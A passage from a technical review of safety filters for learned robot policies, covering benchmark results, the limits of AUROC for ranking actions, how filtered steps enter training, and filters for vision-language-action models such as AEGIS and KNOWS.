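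On LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated manipulation tasks, the policy π0.5 completed 88.0% of episodes without the filter, but only 70.5% were free of violations. With the filter, it completed 83.0%, and 94.0% were free of violations. The share of episodes that were both completed and free of violations rose from 62.0% to 81.5%.

Bolla tested eight combinations of policy and benchmark. The filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points in seven of them and by 30.8 points in the eighth. The largest gain is the least certain because it comes from three kitchen tasks in the RoboCasa benchmark, and a single coffee task accounts for 24 of the 33 episodes that the filter made safe. The policy completed that coffee task in only 8.5% of episodes without the filter and 12.8% with it.

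### Why a good detector can be a poor chooser

Researchers often score a detector by its *AUROC*, the area under the curve that plots detected dangers against false alarms as the threshold changes. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

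Suppose a robot has ten candidate actions beside a crowded shelf, eight of them dangerous, and ten in front of an almost empty table, one of them dangerous. A critic ignores the actions and estimates a danger of 0.8 for every candidate at the shelf and 0.1 for every candidate at the table. There are 99 ways to pair one of the 9 dangerous candidates with one of the 11 safe ones. The critic orders 72 of these pairs correctly, orders 2 wrongly, and ties on 25. Each tie counts as half, so its AUROC is (72 + 12.5) / 99 = 0.85. But it gives all ten candidates at the shelf the same estimate, so it can't help the robot find the two safe ones.

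The risk of an action can be split into two parts:

$$Q(s,a) = g(s) + h(s,a).$$

The first part, $g$, is how dangerous the state is whatever the robot does, and $h$ is what the particular action adds or removes. When a filter compares two actions in the same state, $g$ cancels:

$$Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) = h(s,a_1) - h(s,a_2).$$

A critic that has learned only $g$ can therefore detect danger well and still be useless for choosing an action. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training robots from their own practice, makes a similar point about critics that predict task success, which may recognise successful runs and still fail to pick better actions.

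Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Beyond End-Task Success*, used this split to study how a robot picks a stored demonstration to reuse in a new scene. They ran every demonstration in every scene in simulation, so they knew how each alternative would have turned out. With 50 demonstrations to replay, visual similarity between the old and new scenes predicted success with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 over all pairs. Within a single scene, four of the five similarity measures scored 0.45 to 0.52, which is about chance. Hard scenes are hard for every demonstration, so a score that separates hard scenes from easy ones can do well over all pairs without showing which demonstration to use. The study measured task success, not safety, but it found the same gap between detecting a problem and choosing a better action.

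### What the learned models could do

Bolla trained six safety critics on simulator labels for all 16 candidate actions at each of 46,202 decisions. Five received the candidate action and either exact object positions, the policy's internal features or camera images. The sixth received only the state. Bolla then tested them on object layouts that were not in the training data.

The five critics that took the candidate action as input detected danger with a pooled AUROC of 0.778 to 0.864. The critic without that input scored 0.864, as high as the best of them, so the pooled score mostly measured how dangerous the situation was.

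To measure ranking, Bolla calculated the AUROC at each of 289 *contested* decisions, those with both safe and unsafe candidates, and averaged the results. The five critics scored between 0.551 and 0.560. Even exact object positions didn't help, nor did a training objective that rewarded the correct order.

At contested decisions where the proposed action was unsafe, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, while a random pick would have been safe 39% of the time. The exact simulator always finds a safe candidate at these decisions.

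Models that predict the future did no better. A network trained to predict the movement of the objects and the gripper ranked candidates with an AUROC of 0.571, and a latent world model built on a pretrained image network scored 0.46 and 0.45 on the two LIBERO benchmarks. Bolla also tested the video predictions of Cosmos Policy, a robot policy built from a video model. Its median error in predicting where disturbed objects would end up was 6.5 mm, larger than the 5.8 mm error from assuming that the objects didn't move.

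### How exact do the object positions have to be?

An exact simulator needs the precise position of everything, but a real robot has to estimate positions from sensors. Bolla imitated the errors in these estimates by shifting objects in the simulated copy by small random distances at every decision, except for objects the robot was touching.

The filter's choice of a replacement suffered at much smaller errors than its detection of danger did. On saved decisions from LIBERO-Spatial, a second set of tasks, the filter still recognised unsafe proposals with an AUROC of 0.95 when the median error was 2.35 mm. But the share of cases in which it picked a safe replacement fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for chance.

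In a constructed example, one candidate action would push a bottle 4 mm to the left, which is allowed, and another would push it 6 mm to the right, which is not. If the simulation places the bottle 2 mm too far to the right, it predicts pushes of 6 mm to the left and 4 mm to the right. The filter still flags one candidate as dangerous, but it flags the push to the left instead of the push to the right.

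When Bolla ran the filter with a median position error of 3.18 mm, it lost 70% of its safety gain on LIBERO-Spatial and 34% on LIBERO-10. The LIBERO-10 loss is uncertain because the interval overlaps the one for exact positions. Part of both losses comes from the 5 mm rule. A large position error can make an object appear to have already moved too far, and the filter then can't register a new violation. When Bolla removed this effect, the losses fell to 39% and 21%.

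A small median error doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Bolla trained a network to read object positions from camera images. For objects the robot wasn't handling, the median error was only 0.56 mm, but one reading in ten was off by more than 3.4 mm. The filter's safety gain was 6.5 percentage points smaller with this network than with more consistent random errors of about the same median. The network was also much less accurate for objects the robot was handling, and in a quarter of decisions its readings made the filter treat a rule as already broken.

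The copy needs accurate friction as well as accurate positions. On LIBERO-10, changing the friction in the copy by 10% reduced the share of safe choices to between 64% and 69%, while a median position error of 9.42 mm reduced it only to 82%. A robot can't see friction directly, so better cameras alone wouldn't solve the problem.

### When every candidate is unsafe

Perfect ranking helps only if at least one candidate is safe. When π0.5 proposed an unsafe action, none of 64 candidates was safe in 43% of cases on LIBERO-Spatial and 44% on LIBERO-10. Another 64 candidates included a safe one at only 6.4% of 171 decisions where the first 64 had included none.

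Resampling a trained policy is a limited way to find a substitute, because the samples tend to resemble each other and can all share the same mistake. Trying small systematic changes to the proposed action produced a safe one at 76.6% of the same 171 decisions. These changes didn't improve safety over whole episodes when Bolla used them in place of the fallback motions, but the filter was already at 93.0% in that test, which left little room to improve.

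Bolla also tested the ranking and the fallback motions separately. The full filter's gains are measured, and the values in the other rows are calculated from the reported differences.

| Version of the filter | Safety gain, LIBERO-Spatial | Safety gain, LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and fallback motions | 11.5 points | 23.5 points |
| Fallback motions only | 10.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Ranking only | 5.7 points | 14.0 points |

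Two simple lifting motions therefore produced most of the gain without any ranking of the policy's own candidate actions. They reduced task success on LIBERO-10 by 7.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the full filter.

This result weakens the case for ranking 16 candidates, but the simpler filter still requires a choice between the proposal and a lift. It executes the lift only if the exact simulation shows fewer violations for it than for the proposal. This comparison might be easier for a learned critic, because a lift differs more from the proposal than another sample from the same policy usually does. Bolla reports no test of the critics on this choice, so it is unclear whether they could replace the simulation in the simpler filter.

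### How general is the result?

The critics had little chance to learn to tell safe candidates from unsafe ones. Only 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) were contested, meaning that the 16 candidates included both safe and unsafe actions. In the rest, all 16 had the same label, so the state alone was enough to predict it. All the training data also came from one policy.

In a later check, Bolla retrained critics on different shares of the contested decisions. Ranking was slightly better with all of them than with a quarter, but the rate of safe choices didn't detectably change. Giving the contested decisions more weight, or training on them alone, didn't measurably help. The study can't rule out that a much larger collection of contested situations would produce a better critic.

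Bolla's workshop paper has a single author, and nobody has yet shown the same result on a real robot. The exact filter also couldn't run on one in its present form. Each decision covers 0.25 s of movement, but the check took 0.3 to 0.4 s on average when the proposal was safe and 5 to 8 s when it wasn't. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but the filter also needs an exact simulation of the robot's surroundings, which a real robot doesn't have.

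Pooled detection scores are weak evidence of how well a critic chooses between actions. This finding is more secure than the particular scores, because it follows from how AUROC works and the critic that was never given an action demonstrates it directly. How badly other critics would rank candidate actions depends on their training data.

### Verifiers trained to pick the best sample

A *verifier* scores several candidate actions from a policy so that the robot can execute the best one. Verifiers have improved task success, but this does not necessarily contradict Bolla, because most of them have learned to recognise something other than safety.

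In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on 20 million comparisons between pairs of candidate actions for the same situation. The better action in each pair was the one closer to the human demonstrator's. With 64 candidates, the verifier's choice had 21% less error, measured against the demonstration, than the policy's normal output. On a real robot arm, the success rate over four tasks rose from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials per method.

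This does test ranking within one state, but it ranks actions by how close they are to a demonstration. Suppose the demonstrated path passes 1 cm from a glass. A candidate that deviates 1 cm towards the glass and one that deviates 1 cm away from it have the same error, but only the first hits the glass. Kwok and colleagues report fewer collisions among the benefits but give no collision rate.

They also found that a weak verifier can choose worse actions when given more candidates. This happened to V-GPS, an earlier value-based verifier, when it had more than eight actions to choose from. Repeated draws expose the same weakness in an imperfect safety check. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends searching for inputs that a verifier wrongly accepts, and notes that nobody in robotics has yet done this for a learned verifier.

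Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-VLA*, trained a verifier to accept or reject sequences of five actions. Their labels start from the *advantage*,

$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{4}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $V$ an estimate of the reward still to come. If there is a collision, the second term drops out, and sequences shortly before a failure get an extra penalty. Subtracting $V(s_t)$ removes much of the difficulty of the state, so these labels should contain more information about the action than a plain record of success or failure.

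In a pooled test of about 100,000 sequences, the verifier wrongly accepted 2.0% of the invalid ones and wrongly rejected 4.9% of the valid ones. When the robot drew a new sequence after each rejection, average success on four LIBERO benchmarks rose from 30.79% to 37.62%. Choosing at random among several samples brought no consistent gain, so the verifier evidently selected sequences better suited to the task. But Sun and colleagues did not count safety violations or test whether the verifier could rank candidate sequences from the same state by safety.

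*DIVER* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage of informative decisions by measuring how much the policy's candidates differ at each state and giving states with larger differences more weight in training. On a real arm, the resulting verifier achieved 71.9% success, compared with 65.6% for one trained with equal weights and 58.3% for the policy alone. Each method had 96 trials, so the two verifiers differed by only six successes. The labels again record whether the task succeeded, so it's unclear whether the method would help with safety, where Bolla's own reweighting did not help.

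Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, come closest to testing whether choosing actions by predicted safety helps. Their world model predicts the collision risk and progress of each candidate action, and a separate check based on the robot's geometry and dynamics blocks any candidate that breaks a fixed limit. The model detected collisions with a pooled AUROC of 0.88. A version that did not receive the action still scored 0.84, which fits Bolla's finding that such scores depend mostly on the state. Zhong and colleagues planned to test directly whether the top-ranked candidate leads to fewer collisions than the first proposal, but report that they have not done so.

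They did run the whole system in simulation, with 600 episodes per version.

| How the robot chose | Success | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal, no check | 54% | 18% |
| Learned ranking, no check | 59% | 9% |
| First proposal, with the check | 55% | 4% |
| Random candidate, with the check | 31% | 7% |
| Learned ranking, with the check | 62% | 3% |

Without the fixed check, the learned ranking halved collisions, so a learned model can apparently make some safer choices. The candidates were probably easier to tell apart than Bolla's 16 samples, because they came from a conventional planner and a library of standard movements as well as from the policy. Most of the protection came from the fixed check. With it in place, ranking reduced collisions only from 4% to 3%, a difference that could be chance.

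A robot can end up in a dead end even if it ranks its possible next movements correctly. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores candidates partly by whether the policy is still likely to finish the task safely afterwards. The method needs no training and intervenes only when an alarm goes off. In six simulated settings, it reduced the average safety cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, while the success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's own. In one episode, a robot looking for an apple followed the policy and failed, with a safety cost of 23. A method that considered only the safety of the next movement had a cost of 3 but ended the episode early. The new method reached the apple at a cost of 11.

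## What happens to learning when actions are adjusted?

While a robot is learning, every step it takes becomes training data, including steps where a filter changed the action. On those steps, the policy proposed one action and the robot carried out another, so the learning algorithm has to attribute the result to one of them.

In the braking example, the task policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², and projection replaces this with braking at 1.44 m/s². The arm slows down, and the algorithm receives a reward for the step. If the algorithm records the proposed action, it learns that choosing to accelerate in front of an obstacle ends well, which is true only while the filter is running. If it records the braking, it learns the real effect of braking, but from an action the policy did not choose.

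Recording the proposal treats the filter as part of the robot's surroundings. Krasowski and colleagues write this as a change in the probability of reaching the next state $s'$:

$$T_\varphi(s,a,s') = \begin{cases} T(s,a,s') & \text{if } a \text{ passes the check} \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)\, T(s,\tilde a,s') & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the probability without a filter and $\pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)$ is the probability that the system picks $\tilde a$ as the substitute. The proposed action $a$ doesn't appear in the lower line. All rejected actions therefore have the same consequences, and the algorithm can't learn from them that one was worse than another.

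Projection has a similar effect on the arm. Every proposal above −1.44 m/s² results in the same braking and reward, so nothing in the data discourages the policy from proposing full acceleration again.

### Four ways to record a corrected step

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four kinds of training record, all of which contain the state the robot reached and the reward it received.

- **Proposed action:** the algorithm stores the policy's proposal as if the robot had carried it out.
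- **Proposed action with a penalty:** the algorithm also subtracts something from the reward whenever the filter steps in. The penalty can be constant or, with projection, grow with the size of the correction.
- **Executed action:** the algorithm stores the substitute.
- **Both:** for each corrected step, the algorithm stores the proposal with a penalty and the substitute without one.

Which record is suitable depends on the learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm, such as the widely used PPO, learns only from actions that the latest version of the policy has chosen. In its simplest form, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

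$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],$$

where $A$ measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. This makes good actions more probable and bad ones less probable. But the average is correct only if each action appears in the data as often as the policy chooses it. If the filter turns half of all proposals into braking at 1.44 m/s², and the algorithm stores the braking, that action is far too common in the data.

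An *off-policy* algorithm learns to estimate the value of any action, no matter what chose it, so it can use the executed action as a correct example. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) therefore requires on-policy algorithms to store the proposed action but lets off-policy algorithms store either one. If they store the executed action, the policy can learn from the filter's choices as it would from an expert's.

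Researchers differ on which action to store for learning. According to the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, Cheng's team stored the executed action when training with control barrier functions, while Wabersich and Zeilinger stored the proposed action in their work on predictive filters.

### Comparing replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues tested how these choices affect learning on two simulated tasks. The first was to balance a pendulum upright, with two state variables and one control. The second was to keep a quadrotor hovering at a fixed point while random disturbances pushed it sideways and up or down. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane and had six state variables and two controls.

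One study compared projection, masking and replacement with a random safe action. All three used the same precomputed safe set, so differences in the results couldn't come from one method having a better safety check.

The experiments combined each method with five learning algorithms: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a finite list of actions, and the off-policy algorithms TD3, SAC and DQN. Each combination had ten training runs with different random seeds. A run lasted 60,000 steps for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor.

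None of the protected robots violated a safety rule, while the unprotected ones continued to do so even after their performance had stopped improving. The protected robots also took no longer to reach good performance, and they started from a higher reward. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a smaller range of actions makes exploration faster, although a robot that never tries unsafe actions may learn less about how it moves.

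On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward across all five algorithms when only the proposed action was recorded. It also changed significantly fewer actions than projection did. One reason may be that a random substitute is usually worse for the task than a well-chosen action, so the policy gains by proposing actions that pass the safety check. With projection, the policy does no worse by proposing an unsafe action than by proposing the action at the edge of the safe set.

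Projection also had practical problems. Small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution, so the system needed a backup. An action at the edge of the safe set often left only a small range of safe actions at the next step, and a few unsafe proposals in a row made this range very small.

For both replacement and projection, penalizing the proposed action gave the highest reward and the lowest adjustment rate. With this penalty, which could be a constant, the protected robots did better than the average unprotected robot. Recording the executed action, alone or together with the proposal, helped projection but made replacement worse, probably because the policy is less likely to have chosen a random substitute than a projected action.

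These are averages over five algorithms, and one combination did much worse. When Krasowski and colleagues tested the trained pendulum policies over 30 episodes, PPO with continuous actions, projection and records of the executed actions had an average reward of −1.14, and the filter was still changing 76% of actions. When the records contained the proposed actions instead, the reward was −0.06 and the filter changed nothing. For TD3 and DQN, the reward was between −0.07 and −0.09 with every kind of record, and the filter made no corrections. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording executed actions only for off-policy algorithms.

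Krasowski and colleagues argue that the results from two small control tasks probably transfer to more complicated robots, because engineers often describe such robots with a simpler model plus a disturbance. This is a good argument for the safety result, which follows from the proof whenever the model covers the robot's real behaviour, but a weaker one for the ranking of the methods.

Both tasks reward the robot for staying near one safe point, so a robot that does the task well also avoids most corrections. For an arm that has to reach past a person, these goals conflict. Neither task includes obstacles. The software also represents the safe set in a way that becomes too slow for robots with many more variables. Masking was at a disadvantage with continuous actions because the version tested required a box-shaped safe range. Krasowski and colleagues call for tests on harder tasks, where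 they say it is still unclear how much the choice of substitute action matters.

### Preventing emergency stops

A constant penalty did not succeed in a navigation task, however. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tested penalties on a simulated robot that had to press buttons among obstacles. A shield stopped the robot in emergencies, and PPO trained the policy. A penalty of 0.01 for each use of the shield didn't change how often the robot needed it. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to avoid the shield no matter what, and its task performance collapsed.

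The difference from the hovering task is probably that a robot has to go near obstacles to reach the buttons. A designer then has to find a penalty between two values that both fail, and the right value will change with the task.

Thumm and colleagues instead try to correct an action before it leads to an emergency stop. Their shield, like the one Thumm and Althoff built for a robot arm beside a person, checks only one short step at a time, along with the braking that would follow it. An action can pass this check at first and still trigger a stop halfway through. The new methods therefore check the whole action, along with the braking that would follow it, before the robot starts.

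If the whole action fails, *proactive replacement* samples random actions until one passes or it reaches a fixed number of attempts. If none passes, the robot executes a neutral action, such as zero. *Proactive projection* draws a straight line from the robot's current position to where the action would take it, and finds the longest collision-free part of that line. If the robot is already too close to an obstacle, the system moves it to the nearest point outside the danger zone.

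The shield keeps running in both cases, so a poor substitute can cause an emergency stop but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee.

Checking further ahead makes the system more cautious. For the arm in the earlier experiment, checking a whole 200-millisecond action instead of one 4-millisecond step would extend the prediction by 196 milliseconds. A person who can move at 2 m/s could cover another 39 cm in the extra time, so the system would reject some actions that the shield would never have needed to interrupt. The method replaces sudden stops with earlier and gentler corrections, but it may not reduce their total number.

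Thumm and colleagues compared both methods with constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to keep the number of interventions below a limit. They used the Safety Gym navigation tasks and a task where a robot works with a person, and also ran their approach on a real six-joint arm. They report policies that performed well with no safety violations and few emergency stops.

### Training with the filter that the robot will use

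A designer can also leave out the penalty and let the policy learn from the filter's effect on the task. If a correction slows the robot, the reward drops, and training tends to make the policy less likely to choose actions that need correcting.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this approach need not reduce performance in the long run. The proof assumes an ideal filter, one that blocks every unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged. A policy that chooses only safe actions behaves the same with or without the filter, so the filter can't rule out the best safe policy. The robot also can't do better than the best safe policy, because it carries out only safe actions, whatever its own policy proposes. The result describes performance after unlimited training, so it doesn't show how quickly the robot learns. It also requires the same filter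 in training and in use.

*Turning Safety into Competence* tests the idea on four-legged robots that play against each other. Each robot tries to be the first to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 m field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained the safety filter, then kept it fixed while they trained the task policy with a variant of PPO in 8,192 parallel simulations. In about a third of the games, the opponent was an earlier version of the policy, so that the robot didn't specialise against a single style of play. The reward contained no term for the filter's interventions.

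The comparison policies learned safety and the task together. One method ended the run at a violation, one subtracted a penalty, and two limited the number of violations. The researchers tested each policy as trained and again with the filter added after training. They also ran a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender. In the table, the first figure is without the filter and the second is with it.

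| Training method | Wins, equal roles | Games without a violation | Wins, attack and defence | Games without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run ends at a violation | 56% / 51% | 84% / 88% | 68% / 46% | 70% / 69% |
| Penalty for violations | 53% / 54% | 76% / 89% | 51% / 42% | 69% / 77% |
| Limit on violations (CPO) | 38% / 41% | 65% / 84% | 22% / 31% | 47% / 71% |
| Limit on violations (Lagrangian) | 37% / 45% | 69% / 92% | 63% / 50% | 68% / 76% |
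| Trained with the filter | 77% | 90% | 78% | 88% |

Adding the filter afterwards made most of the robots safer but didn't make them competitive. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rate of the policy that had learned from ended runs by 22 percentage points without making it safer. *Turning Safety into Competence* attributes this to policies that keep proposing unsafe actions, which the filter keeps interrupting. The paper doesn't report how often actions were adjusted, which would test this explanation directly.

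The robots trained with the filter learned feints and sudden turns earlier than the others. The filter steadied a robot that was about to fall, so the game continued and the policy could learn more about winning. But the filter was a trained network rather than the ideal filter in the theorem, and at least one game in ten still contained a violation.

The researchers also had a real robot play against a person, with ten trials per role. The filter-trained robot scored in seven trials as attacker and held the line in seven as defender, compared with five and six for the best alternative. These differences are too small to be reliable. The alternatives also ran without a filter, so the trials can't separate the benefit of training with a filter from the benefit of running with one.

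*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the task policy together instead of training the filter first and freezing it. The task policy learns on-policy from its latest runs, with no safety term in its reward. The safety critic, backup policy and filter learn off-policy from a store of old steps. Keeping old steps matters because as a policy improves, it visits dangerous states less often, and the critic's estimates for those states could otherwise get worse.

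### Blending instead of switching

Abrupt corrections can make learning harder. Algorithms such as SAC improve a policy by using the critic to find the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the expected reward. When a filter switches to a backup controller, a small change in the proposed action has no effect on what the robot does. Cao and colleagues point out that the policy then gets little information about how to avoid the next intervention.

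PPO has less trouble with this, because it needs only the probability of the proposed action and the reward that followed. This may partly explain why filtered training worked for the robots that played against each other. With any algorithm, though, rejected proposals still all lead to the same result.

Cao and colleagues' method, AutoSafe, mixes the proposal with the action of a safe controller:

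$$\tilde a = (1-\lambda)\,a^{\text{task}} + \lambda\, a^{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on the safety margin $\tilde\Delta$, which is 1 in clearly safe states and 0 at the boundary:

$$\lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\tilde\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

A larger $p$ delays the safe controller's influence until the state is closer to the boundary. Halfway there, the controller's weight is 38% with $p$ = 1 and 0.7% with $p$ = 10. A small network, trained together with the policy, sets $p$ for each state. Mixing in the safe controller's action also reduces random exploration near the boundary. When the controller's weight is 38%, the random variation in the action is 62% of its usual size, and at the boundary it disappears.

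A blend of a dangerous action and a safe one isn't necessarily safe. If the braking arm mixed full acceleration with full braking at a weight of 38%, it would still accelerate at about 0.5 m/s². Averaging a left turn and a right turn around a post leads straight into it. AutoSafe therefore also sets $\lambda$ to 1 when the monitor detects an imminent violation, which gives the safe controller full control. The guarantee comes from this hard rule and the equations behind the safe controller, while the blending mainly helps the policy learn.

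Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe with an abrupt switch to the same kind of safe controller. All the methods used SAC, with five training runs each. One task, controlling blood glucose with insulin, did not involve a robot. Each cell gives the total reward followed by the number of violations.

| Simulated task | No protection | Abrupt switch | Gradual blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479; 74 | 385; 0 | 478; 0 |
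| Controlling blood glucose | −155; 24 | −124; 0 | −131; 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6; 2,437 | 17.5; 50 | 741; 0 |
| Walking over uneven ground | 602; 1,896 | 1,881; 0.2 | 2,015; 0 |

The gain is very large for the quadrotor. It is uncertain for the walking robot, where results varied by several hundred points between runs. In the glucose control task, the abrupt switch did slightly better. A projection method based on control barrier functions had more than 17,000 violations in the walking task, about nine times as many as with no protection. The implementation probably didn't suit the task, so this comparison is weak evidence about projection in general.

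A second experiment shows more clearly that abrupt switching disrupts learning when the safe controller's goal conflicts with the task. The safe controller always drove the cart to the centre of its track, while the task was to balance the pole at the centre, 10 cm away or 20 cm away. With abrupt switching and an off-centre target, interventions fell at first but stopped falling after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the critic's errors rose sharply and the policy stopped improving. With blending, the safe controller's share kept falling, and the network learned a higher $p$ as the conflict grew.

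This fits the benchmark results of Krasowski and colleagues, where replacement did well on tasks in which staying safe also helped reach the goal. Blending is most useful when the backup controller's actions hinder the task.

On a real cart and pole, a small on-board computer ran the controller 50 times a second while a separate workstation updated the policy. The cart stayed safe in three training runs, and the safe controller's share fell as the policy improved. The method needs a safe controller that works throughout the safe region and a model to derive it from. These requirements limit its use on more complicated robots.

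### Does the policy come to rely on its filter?

A policy always trained with a safety filter may never learn to act safely on its own. *Safety Filtering While Training* acknowledges that such a policy may come to depend on the filter and perform badly without it.

The direct test of whether a robot has learned to act safely without the filter would be to switch the filter off after training, in simulation, and count the violations. Krasowski and colleagues left it on in their final tests, as did *Turning Safety into Competence*, so their evidence is indirect. The adjustment rate at the end of training gives some indication, because removing a filter that no longer changes any actions would make no difference.

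By this measure, reliance varies widely. Most of the pendulum policies in the benchmark needed no corrections after training, but the PPO policy that had learned only from executed actions needed them on 76% of steps. Its own proposed actions never entered the training data, so the algorithm got no direct signal that they were bad. Reliance also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues' quadruped almost stopped needing its recovery controller in energy-efficient walking, but still depended on it most of the time when balancing on two legs.

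A low adjustment rate can also be misleading. If a robot makes ten decisions per second and the filter corrects one in a thousand, that is one correction every 100 seconds. Each correction might be preventing a crash.

The usual reply is that relying on the filter does no harm if the filter stays on. *Safety Filtering While Training* assumes that it will, and the proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* depends on the same assumption. Policies trained without a filter can still break rules when they act without one. In the game between quadrupeds, the four comparison policies trained and played without a filter, and they broke a rule in 16% to 35% of games with equal roles.

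A filter can fail even while it is switched on, for example if a camera misses an obstacle or the floor is more slippery than the model assumes. A policy that encountered few dangerous states in training is then badly prepared for them. Penalizing corrections reduces this risk by encouraging the policy to propose safe actions, and it improved performance in the benchmark. In the button task, though, the robot stopped using its shield only under a penalty that also kept it from doing the task.

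## Can pretrained robot policies finish the task after a correction?

A policy that trains with its filter running can learn what to do after a correction. But VLA policies usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations in which a person steers the arm through the task, and engineers add the filter after training.

A correction can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration contains. Suppose every demonstration carries a sponge straight across the table to a basket, and someone puts a bottle in the way. The filter lifts the gripper over the bottle. The cameras now show the table from an unfamiliar height, and the policy has no example of how to get back down to the basket. Its next action is unreliable and may take the arm even further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this *distribution shift*, because the distribution of states the robot meets no longer matches the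 one in its training data.

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested how a safety filter affects task completion on a real arm. They blocked the direct route with an obstacle and ran the same policies 20 times with the filter and 20 times without it. Without the filter, π0.5 put a sponge into a basket in 6 runs and closed a drawer in 9, but it hit the obstacle every time. With the filter, it never hit the obstacle but finished each task only once. A second VLA policy, GR00T N1.5, completed the tasks more often than π0.5 when the filter was on. It finished the sponge task 8 times with the filter and 7 times without it, and the drawer task 8 times with the filter and 14 times without it.

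A collision rate or a success rate alone would not show this trade-off. A more useful measure is *safe success*, the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without a collision.

### Attaching a geometric filter to a VLA policy

A control barrier function needs to know where the obstacles are, while a VLA policy receives only camera images, an instruction and the arm's own position. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built a filter called AEGIS that closes this gap in four steps:

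1. A vision-language model, a network that processes images and text together, receives the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. A second network finds that object in the image.
3. Depth cameras turn this part of the image into points in space, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. Another ellipsoid represents the gripper.
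4. A quadratic program finds the action closest to the policy's own that satisfies the CBF condition, with the distance between the two ellipsoids as $h$.

The last step takes about 0.36 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues set the rate in the CBF condition to 10 per second, so the gripper may approach at up to 0.2 m/s when it is 2 cm away and 0.1 m/s at 1 cm. The condition therefore doesn't slow a gripper moving towards a bottle at 0.2 m/s until the last 2 cm.

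Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the ellipsoids enclose both. But their software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements, so an ellipsoid may leave out part of an object, such as the neck of a bottle. The language model can also name the wrong object, and the proof doesn't cover the rest of the arm.

### The SafeLIBERO benchmark

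The standard LIBERO tasks rarely put anything in the robot's way, so Hu and colleagues added obstacles to 16 of them to make SafeLIBERO. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) lists six kinds of obstacle: a moka pot, a storage box, a milk carton, a wine bottle, a mug and a book. The obstacle stands close to the target object in Level I and on the route in Level II. Hu and colleagues ran each of the resulting 32 scenarios 50 times. An episode counts as a collision if the obstacle moves more than 1 mm, but the robot may carry on and finish the task.

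The table gives the share of episodes without a collision, followed by the share in which π0.5 finished the task. In the first row, the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it.

| Setting | π0.5 alone | π0.5 with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, no rotation | 18.7%; 50.9% | 77.9%; 68.1% |
| All tasks, full movement | 17.1%; 57.8% | 68.9%; 67.5% |
| Long tasks, full movement | 16.5%; 54.3% | 59.8%; 46.3% |

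On average, the AEGIS filter improved task success as well as safety. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered robot often knocks over the obstacle, which then hides or blocks the target. In the long, two-part tasks, success fell when the robot could rotate its gripper. They found that AEGIS sometimes pushed the gripper to heights rare in the training data, where the policy behaved erratically.

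Hu and colleagues don't report how often the robot finished the task without a collision. Their averages for full movement put the rate between 36.4%, if failures and collisions overlapped as little as possible, and 67.5%, if every successful episode was free of collisions. Later tests of AEGIS suggest a figure in the lower half of this range or below it. One team measured 47.2% for AEGIS. *DetAug* (2026), which trains policies on artificial detours, reports 52.2% for its own method and over 20 points less for the next best, even after leaving out several tasks that every method failed. In that comparison, AEGIS avoided most collisions but often ran out of time because the policy found no way past the obstacle.

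The original study also ran AEGIS on a real robot arm for two tasks, but Hu and colleagues show these runs only on video and report no success rates.

### Reading the target from the policy's own attention

A filter has to let the gripper touch the target object but keep it away from everything else. AEGIS uses a vision-language model to tell the target from the obstacles. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Model Already Knows* that such models are too slow to run at every step, so existing filters query them only once, at the start. If an obstacle moves later, the filter still keeps the gripper away from the obstacle's old position.

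Their filter, KNOWS, identifies the target from the policy's own attention weights. A VLA policy contains hundreds of *attention heads*, parts of the network that assign a weight to each patch of the camera image. Park, Zhang and colleagues recorded these weights in four episodes and found that a few heads consistently gave high weights to the object the robot was about to handle. They used the best of these heads for all the tasks.

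For every object $i$, the filter adds up the attention $m_{i,t}$ that falls on it over the last few frames and divides by its visible area $\alpha_{i,t}$ in the image:

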